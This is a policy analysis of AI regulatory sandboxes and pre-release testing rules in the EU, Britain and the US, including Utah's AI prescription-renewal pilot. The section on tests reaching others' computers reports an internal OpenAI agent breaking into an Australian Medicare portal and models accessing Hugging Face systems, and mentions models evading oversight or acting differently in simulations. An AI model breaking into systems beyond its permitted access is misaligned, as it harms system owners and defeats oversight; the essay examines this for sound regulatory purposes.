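The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, either its own or a shared one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

The start dates for the duties on high-risk systems have moved too. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as toys and lifts. A company that applied to a new sandbox on the day of the national deadline could wait until November for an answer, leaving it about a month before the first duties took effect. Countries that open their sandboxes at the last moment will give companies very little help in preparing.

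The July amendment also allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox. The sandbox would cover most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Small companies would get priority, but few of them train their own general-purpose models. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model would normally need a national sandbox.

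National authorities have had to prepare without the Commission's detailed rules. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by April 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a progress review for the European Parliament's research service. The July amendment then required the rules to cover more, including how data protection authorities take part.

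Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, which found that only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Ahern identifies three challenges for governments: building capacity, coordinating with one another and making the sandboxes attractive to companies.

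Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. This is a real benefit from a small program, because companies across the EU can use the guidelines, including the many that will never enter a sandbox. But readers can't tell from the guidelines how often the 12 systems make mistakes or whether they have hurt anyone. Even if none of the 12 had a serious fault, up to 22% of similar systems could still have one, at the 95% confidence level.

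Staffing will limit how much larger these programs can grow. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), noted that the draft rules let authorities favour particular sectors each year because their resources are limited. It worried that an authority might select a project and only later find that it did not fit its priorities or resources. An authority without enough staff to meet demand must either turn companies away or watch each one less closely. Marcelin cites a World Bank study of financial sandboxes, which warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

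Some countries will have more money and expertise than others. Marcelin warns that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. Article 58 strengthens that incentive because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect across the EU, so an exit report from a lenient authority would carry as much weight as one from a strict authority.

For now, companies have little reason to join a sandbox. Most of the duties that could lead to a fine for a high-risk system don't apply yet, and the Act lets companies test some of these systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox.

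### Temporary exemptions beyond AI

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes covering all kinds of innovation, alongside a planned European Innovation Act. Member states agreed to the recommendation in December. It isn't binding (Divissenko 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*). Europalov describes it as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so it should leave the AI Act's sandboxes as they are.

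The recommendation allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements within a sandbox, according to a Council statement on 4 December reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It asks governments to set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover who is eligible, who is liable and how a product goes on sale after the test. Governments should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm.

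The effect on safety will depend on the national laws that create the exemptions. A government could follow the advice on exemptions and ignore the advice on stopping harmful tests without breaking any EU rule. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government briefing published in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). That is understandable for a text without legal force, but it means each government must work out which rules it can safely suspend.

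The Council also wants joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. This could be the most useful part if the guidance covers injuries and losses among the people exposed and includes a comparison with people who used something else. If it covers only how many companies took part and how quickly they reached the market, European evaluations will have the same gap as the British financial record.

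Divissenko calls the proposal "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". On that reading, governments would learn from trials which rules they can do without. The American groups that back the SANDBOX Act hope for the same thing.

### Britain's Airlock and Growth Lab

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, launched its AI Airlock in 2024. Developers and the regulator use the developers' own products as test cases to work out what evidence would show that some kinds of medical AI are safe, a question nobody has settled. The devices still have to meet the ordinary requirements before they go on sale.

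The MHRA chose five products for the first phase. One writes the summary of a radiology report and another answers doctors' questions from national clinical guidelines, so both could produce fluent but false statements. A third predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease will get worse, and doctors need to understand why it has flagged someone. The fourth helps plan cancer care, and the fifth monitors hospital AI tools for a loss of accuracy. A second phase followed in 2025 with seven products, including software that takes notes during consultations and tools for diagnosing cancer and eye disease.

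The Airlock's work can raise the safety bar. A reliable way to catch false statements in radiology summaries would let the MHRA demand better evidence for every later product that writes them, and developers can work on such a method using old scans, without putting patients at risk. But the Airlock was designed to improve methods and does not measure how often patients come to harm.

The Airlock's November 2026 round is about mental health, where harm is particularly hard to measure. Many people with depression get worse for a time whatever treatment they have. If a patient deteriorates after weeks of talking to a chatbot, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the chatbot caused the decline. A test would need a comparison group and months of follow-up.

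The AI Growth Lab, which the British government proposed in October 2025, would go much further than the Airlock. Companies would test AI products while officials switched off or modified particular regulations for a limited time. The government suggested healthcare, transport, professional services and robotics in manufacturing as possible areas. The Growth Lab would need new legal powers because it is meant to relax requirements set in legislation, whereas the FCA can waive only its own rules.

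The government proposed barring the sandbox from relaxing some protections, including those for fundamental rights and workers. It also raised the idea of making successful changes permanent faster than ordinary legislation allows. This would help where a rule plainly serves no purpose, but it would be risky where the rule guards against a rare harm, because Parliament would have less time to consider what a small trial had missed.

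### The four schemes on the four measures

| Scheme | Legal duty | Evidence threshold | Harm rate | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandbox | Unchanged for sale; looser limits on reusing personal data | Unchanged for sale; lower for people in real-world tests, with agreed safeguards | Unknown | Damages kept; no fines for companies that follow the plan in good faith |
| Council recommendation | Lower wherever a country grants an exemption | Depends on national conditions | Unknown | Depends on national rules on liability |
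| AI Airlock | Unchanged | Unchanged now; could rise as methods improve | Not measured | Unchanged |
| AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Lower for the rules that officials modify | Depends on the terms of each test | No trials to measure | Depends on the legislation |

The EU sandbox needs two entries for its evidence threshold, one for buyers and one for people in real-world tests. Buyers get a system that has been through its conformity assessment, but people in a test may encounter it before then, when their only protection is the plan agreed between the company and the authority. How well that plan protects them will vary with the authority's expertise.

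The EU's annual reports could eventually help establish the harm rate. A country that opens its sandbox at the August 2027 deadline will have to start reporting in August 2028. Article 57 requires the reports to cover incidents, but it doesn't require authorities to state how many people each system affected or for how long. Without those figures, nobody could calculate a rate from the incidents. The Commission could ask for both in its detailed rules.

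## Exemptions for AI research and testing before sale

Companies can do most of their AI testing in Europe without a sandbox, because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale or into use. The exemption makes sense for a system that stays in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and can reach other people's computers. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal during internal training and evaluation.

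### What the AI Act leaves out

The Act has two exemptions for research and testing. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development work on AI before it reaches the market or goes into service. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of both.

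The exemption for scientific research has no end date. A university that builds a model to predict the shapes of proteins, and uses it only for research, never has to comply with the Act. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, points out that using a commercial chatbot in a study doesn't make the chatbot exempt. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the limits on the research exemption shut out "all but the least commercial R&D efforts".

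The pre-sale exemption ends when a business supplies the product to someone else or starts using it itself for its intended purpose. Supplying it for free counts, so a company can't stay exempt by calling a public release a "beta". Other EU laws, including data protection law, apply throughout.

The pre-sale exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Suppose a company has written software that ranks job applicants. Testing it on old applications doesn't affect who gets a job, but if an employer uses the rankings to choose among current applicants, then even before the software is sold, a fault could keep someone from being hired. Those applicants face the same risk as they would after a sale, so the product being unfinished doesn't justify leaving them unprotected.

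A real-world test counts as a market launch unless the company meets all the conditions for testing, either in a sandbox or under Article 60, and regulators may treat such a launch as unlawful. This rule applies only to the exemption for testing before sale, so a purely scientific system that researchers try out on the public may fall outside the Act altogether. Ethics committees and data protection law would then be left to protect the people involved.

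### Testing on the public without a sandbox

Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. The company first sends the national authority that polices AI products a plan covering the test's aims, methods, place, length and participants. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An understaffed authority could therefore approve a risky test by failing to reply in time.

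The company must also register the test in an EU database. Under Article 71, only the Commission and the national authorities can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six without fresh approval if it notifies the authority and explains why.

Article 61 requires informed consent. Before the test begins, the company must tell participants what it is for, how long it will last, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or ignored. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can have their data deleted. Police tests don't require consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police or the company must delete those people's data afterwards.

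Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is a good safeguard for the hiring software, because a recruiter can reread the applications. But it only works if somebody notices a mistake in time, since an employer can't easily take back a job it has given to someone else.

The company must report any serious incident. It must also deal with the cause at once, or else suspend or end the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The company stays liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

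Until this year, Article 60 covered only systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The European Union's July 2026 amendment extended it to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, toys and lifts. The change took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The rule about reversing decisions will restrict these tests more tightly because some harms, such as an injury from a faulty lift, can't be undone, although a doctor can disregard a wrong suggestion from diagnostic software.

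The amendment also added Article 60a, which lets each country decide whether to allow similar tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. For these tests, the company and the authority have to agree on the plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. Most of the other safeguards carry over, including consent, the time limit and incident reports, but registration in the EU database and the requirement that decisions be reversible do not. Lawmakers could hardly have kept the reversibility requirement, because braking too late can't be undone. Without it, the people around the vehicle depend more on the plan. Consent won't help most of them, since the Act requires it only from people who take part in the test, and a pedestrian crossing the road probably doesn't count.

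### How drug trials differ

Drug companies also test products before selling them, but the law regulates trials on people as a separate stage. In the United States, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a trial plan before it gives a new drug to anyone.

| | US trial of a new drug | Article 60 test of high-risk AI | Testing that the AI Act exempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The company may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | The authority approves the plan, or lets 30 days pass | None |
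| Ethics review | An independent committee must approve the trial | Only if another law requires it | Only if another law requires it |
| Consent | Required, with narrow exceptions such as emergencies | Required, except in some police tests | Not required by the Act |
| Scale | Usually starts with 20 to 80 people and grows in stages | Whatever the plan says | No limit |
| Reports of harm | Within 15 days for serious, unexpected reactions; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | Generally within 15 days for serious incidents; 10 after a death | Not required by the Act |

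American drug trials can also be approved by silence, since they can begin if the FDA has not responded within 30 days. But an ethics committee must still review and approve the plan. Under Article 60, a test may get no independent review at all if the authority is too busy.

Drug trials also grow in stages, so a common and severe side effect should appear while only a few dozen people are taking the drug. Article 60 does not stop a company from proposing a large test from the start, although an attentive authority could refuse it.

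European law comes fairly close to the drug model for high-risk AI, but it has no equivalent rules for AI systems outside the high-risk categories, such as a general-purpose agent that searches the web and writes code. Requiring consent would also give much less protection in tests of such a system, because an agent with internet access may affect people who have never heard of the test, such as the owner of a website.

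### When a test reaches someone else's computer

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no sign of access to patients' records or personal information.

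The incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologises for it. The agent was not in ordinary use by a customer. After a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency didn't notice the email until the next day, and confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September.

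The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described another such case from earlier that summer. While OpenAI was measuring the most its models could do in a cyberattack, a group of them, including an unreleased prototype, accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

These cases suggest that a product can hurt outsiders before its release. Small trials tend to miss rare harms, but AI developers run so many tests that rare behaviour can cause harm during testing. If an agent broke into an outside system once in every 100 million runs, a billion runs would produce about ten break-ins.

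If the portal had belonged to a European agency, the AI Act might not have helped. The agent was working on live websites rather than in a simulation, but the Act describes real-world testing as a way to check that a system meets the Act's requirements, which doesn't obviously cover a training run. Article 60 provides an approval procedure only for high-risk systems, and research on medical spending isn't a high-risk use. Even under Article 60, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach as a serious incident. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that exposes no personal data and breaks nothing may not meet that definition.

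Ordinary law still applies to a company whose test goes wrong, and the owner of a damaged system could sue. Criminal law is harder to apply, because computer crimes usually require intent and OpenAI's staff did not mean to break into anything.

### Rules on models used inside a company

AI developers also use new models for their own work, such as writing software, before outsiders can buy them. Lawmakers have only begun to regulate this internal use.

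California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risks from internal use and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't require state approval before a company starts using a model.

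The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The shorter deadline would probably have made no difference in the Medicare case. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody is unlikely to qualify. A reporting deadline also can't start until the company knows about the incident, and in this case the company took weeks to find out. A duty to monitor agents while they are running would have been more useful than a shorter deadline.

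European law depends more on whether a model has been released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An introductory passage in the Act also exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the main safety report to the AI Office is tied to the model's launch, so a company that kept a powerful model to itself for a year could delay that report by a year.

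### The case for leaving research alone

Most AI experiments affect nobody outside the organisation that runs them. A student who trains a small model, or a company that tries 50 versions of a program before choosing one, would gain little by filing a plan for each attempt, and no regulator could read them all. A company also can't prove that a product meets the Act's requirements before building it.

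Safety researchers need access to dangerous systems. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it try, and they may have to remove the safeguards that normally make it refuse. If the law penalised companies for what they discovered this way, they would have a reason to test less and release products they understood poorly.

The July amendment shows that a law can protect such work without exempting all testing. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but an introductory passage states that testers may legitimately use a system to check whether it complies with the ban, if national law provides a defence.

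The case for exempting research is also weaker once an experiment can reach strangers' computers. Lawmakers could end the exemption at that point instead of at the point of sale. Experiments on an isolated system would stay exempt. A company that gave an agent access to the live internet would have to record what the agent did, watch it closely enough to stop it, and promptly tell the owner of any system it had entered. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for official approval before starting.

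Such a rule would have drawbacks. Simulated websites are a poor substitute for real ones, and a capable model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. Monitoring billions of runs would be expensive, and other AI systems, which can miss things too, would have to do much of it. A company could also be wrong about whether a test is isolated, especially when the test measures how well the model can break into computers.

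## American AI waivers and the Utah prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than the European sandboxes by suspending rules for an AI product that the public already uses. Since January 2026, a system made by the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals, which state law reserves for licensed professionals. In the first five months, Doctronic's own doctors usually agreed with the system's decisions, but the published figures don't cover what happened to patients. In the autumn, Utah let another company's AI write first prescriptions for acne. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill in Congress, would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years.

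### What the SANDBOX Act would allow

The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, when AGORA copied its text in February 2026.

Under the bill, a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and list the federal rules it wanted to avoid. OSTP would pass the application to the agencies that enforce those rules, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If an agency didn't answer in time, OSTP would presume the agency had no objection. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for some real-world tests, but a waiver under the bill would last much longer, at two years with up to four renewals.

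OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its written agreement with the government. The company wouldn't have to show that the trial had resolved any safety question. The bill would let OSTP revoke a waiver only for a breach of that agreement. OSTP would first have to give the company 30 days to fix the breach, which is longer than California took to suspend Cruise's driverless permits.

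If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to OSTP, which could reverse the decision. OSTP could also request waivers itself, for any company to use. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that if an agency turned down such a request, OSTP could appeal to itself. The program's stated purpose is to encourage AI products, jobs and economic opportunities. OSTP, whose role in the program is to promote AI, could therefore overrule an agency with decades of experience in car safety or lending on a question of risk.

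Agencies would have to weigh a plan's benefits, which can include efficiency gains for the company, against its risks. The bill limits "economic damage" to tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A ruinous loan might not qualify, but it could count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which agencies must also consider.

The reporting rules are stronger. If a consumer were harmed, the company would have to report it within 72 hours of the incident, regardless of when the company learned of it, which gives companies a reason to watch their products closely. Companies would also have to state how many consumers they served, and OSTP would have to give Congress yearly totals of the people affected and a description of any harm. Those numbers could be used to estimate a rough harm rate, which may not be possible with the incident reports from European sandboxes.

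Congress could act by simple majority on OSTP's yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, without the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. OSTP would have to include rules that agencies had refused to waive and explain why Congress should change them. No trial under the program would have tested what happens without those rules, so OSTP would need other evidence.

### Who can waive what in Utah and Texas

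State programs can waive only state law. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and the office explains its powers in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Texas set up its program in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency that enforces the rule, but OSTP can overrule a refusal | The AI office and the head of the agency that enforces the rule, who must both agree | The Department of Information Resources, with approval from any other agency concerned |
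| What stays in force | Federal statutes, state law and consumers' existing claims for damages | Federal law and every state rule that the agreement doesn't name | Federal law and the state's own bans on certain harmful uses of AI |
| Time limit | Two years, renewable up to ten | One year, with up to two one-year extensions | Three years, or longer for good cause |
| Recourse | Agencies can't punish breaches of waived rules; consumers can still sue | The agency gives up enforcement of the named rules; injured people can still sue | The attorney general and agencies can't punish breaches of waived rules; the limits don't mention private lawsuits |
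| Regular reports | Three in the first two years, plus incident reports | Monthly | Quarterly |

A trial can run for three years in either state, but Utah's officials must decide twice during that time whether to continue it. Utah can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas OSTP would have to wait for a breach.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms of the prescription pilot. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for twelve months.

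A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent illness, and the system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, including antidepressants, blood thinners and birth control pills.

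The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, such as the duty to give patients access to their medical records. It agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who serves only as the named prescriber, relying on the AI and never dealing with the patient.

The promise to the named prescriber will matter most once doctors stop checking every renewal, because a prescription could then carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it. In its FAQ, the office tells patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". These statements are hard to reconcile with the signed agreement.

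Patients formally kept every legal remedy against Doctronic, but the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but an injured patient who read them could easily have given up on a claim. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, about four months into the pilot, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now prohibits participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance that covers AI errors or to insure themselves.

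Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its system approved and refused, how often reviewing doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm to a patient's health that it becomes aware of, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so and no general duty to check on patients later. Doctronic may therefore never learn of some harms, for example if a patient whose blood thinner it renewed goes to hospital with internal bleeding and doesn't tell the company.

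### The three phases and the 250-case threshold

The agreement reduces human review in stages.

| Phase | Patients, under the 2025 agreement | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Doctors review every renewal after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month |

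The first threshold has since changed. In the signed text, the threshold is a number of patients, but the office's FAQ describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total. Under the new rule, each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move to phase two.

This is an improvement, because doctors might otherwise have reviewed 250 renewals of blood pressure pills and learned nothing about antidepressants. Its value depends on how broad the groups are. The drug list in the agreement has at least nine classes, one of which contains both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If the office uses those classes, a run of aspirin renewals could help apixaban move to lighter review. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an injury would still be compatible with a harm rate of up to 1.2% in that group.

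The Doctronic agreement also sets no minimum for how often doctors must agree with the AI, though it requires the company to measure this. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set minimums. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### The first five months

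Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are only loosely relevant to prescription renewals, where the danger is that a drug someone has taken for years has become unsafe for them.

Utah published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Reviewers thought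 this was right in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce calls the sample small. The percentages would give the following counts for a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first doctor agrees | 655 |
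| First doctor wants more information, but the second accepts the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepts the renewal on the information available | 22 |
| AI passes the case to a doctor, who thinks that was right | 193 |
| AI passes the case to a doctor, who thinks it was too cautious | 87 |

The 22 cases in the third row matter most for safety because, without a doctor's check, those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy. Most of the patients might have been fine. In phase three, when doctors review 5–10% of renewals, they would see only one or two of the 22.

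Without the case count, nobody can tell how precise these figures are. If the 97% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true share that neither doctor would accept could be from under 1% to about 8%. If it came from 1,000, the range would be about 2% to 4%.

The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favor. Doctronic asked for a second opinion only when the first doctor objected, which could raise the score but never lower it. A second doctor might have objected to some renewals the first one approved.

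Fierce attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to normal disagreement between reviewers, but that can explain only part of it. If doctors objected to renewals at random, the second doctor would have accepted about 91% of the disputed cases, the same share that the first doctor accepted overall. The second doctor accepted only about two-thirds. Either the disputed cases were more doubtful, or the first doctor's objection influenced the second. Measuring how often two doctors disagree about ordinary renewals would help settle this. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* says officials expect companies to publish such a baseline every quarter.

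The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been inclined to approve their employer's product. Utah has begun an independent review. Repeating the exercise with outside doctors who don't know what the AI recommended would provide much stronger evidence.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since it was often too cautious. But the office wrote that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Any such change would also make the May figures a less reliable guide to the system, because they come from the more cautious version.

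In the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the launch, the office wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with reviewing doctors as carrying "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. A doctor had to approve every renewal during this period, so all of these results describe the AI and the doctor together.

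### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

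The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They called the board's role advisory and invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. The doctor's review was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't answer the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor, as the later phases allow.

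The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the office now presents new medical proposals to it before approval. But ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had in effect been told "you don't have a say in it".

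Public criticism led to some changes to Doctronic's drug list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned several of the drugs, and in its May memo the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. The clinicians who vetted the list before launch had removed several riskier drugs but left these two. More experts reading the list beforehand could have found the mistake without a live trial.

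The memo also shows that the list was riskier than officials had described. They wrote that the list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later they proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing apixaban and two other drugs that prevent blood clots, and ask patients about signs of bleeding at each renewal.

The hardest question in the memo was whether the AI should see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Officials admitted that this history matters most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot covers. They still decided not to require access to it, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict rule could have excluded many of the people with the most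 to gain. Officials proposed that Doctronic instead encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline.

They also argued that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record. In Utah, a pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The comparison is fair as far as the paperwork goes, but as the memo acknowledges, a pharmacist or emergency doctor can partly make up for a missing record by seeing and talking to the patient, and the AI can't do the same.

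### The federal law that Utah can't waive

If Doctronic's software counts as a medical device, federal law may require the FDA to review it. The company's executives consider the software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

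If federal law applies, the FDA's inaction amounts to a second exemption, without the conditions Utah attached to the first. No federal agreement limits how long this exemption lasts or requires Doctronic to report harm to the FDA. The SANDBOX Act could provide such an agreement, but only for the FDA's own rules, because the Act can't suspend the statute they are based on.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

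Utah has since approved four more medical pilots.

| Company | What its AI may do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances | Agreement in place |
| Nolla Health | Assess acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels for it | Running |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Not yet started |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women | Not yet started |

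Nolla's pilot is the biggest change, because its AI decides whether a patient needs a drug in the first place. The company must exclude anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

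Published accounts of the safeguards differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor approving each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor checks them daily. The office's FAQ describes two independent doctors approving each early prescription, with a move to weekly checks only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never treats a patient it should have excluded.

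Nolla's pass mark is lower than Legion's, although starting a treatment is usually a harder decision than continuing one. That may be reasonable, because the wrong acne cream will rarely do as much damage as the wrong psychiatric drug, and the office's policy is to demand more evidence where mistakes do more harm. By the same reasoning, Doctronic should have had a high pass mark from the start, since its drug list includes blood thinners. Its 91% from first reviewers, and even its 97% from either reviewer, would fall short of the standard set for Legion.

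### Expansion before outcomes

Utah expanded the program before it had evidence of how patients fared. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the office wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The latest published results appear to be the figures for the first five months, which measure agreement between doctors and the AI. The Utah Legislature requires the office to report its findings and outcomes before 30 November each year. Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026, and the office's FAQ describes any extension as a separate decision and does not announce one.

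The expansion is easier to defend if the aim was to learn how to supervise medical AI. The newer pilots have tighter terms than Doctronic's first agreement. Companies whose AI starts new treatments must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which a doctor must again approve every prescription. Stevens (2026) reported in October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that new proposals will also go to outside evaluators. Officials evidently learned from the dispute over Doctronic, but better supervision of an acne pilot doesn't show whether the earlier renewals were safe. Even if they were, that wouldn't show that an AI can diagnose acne.

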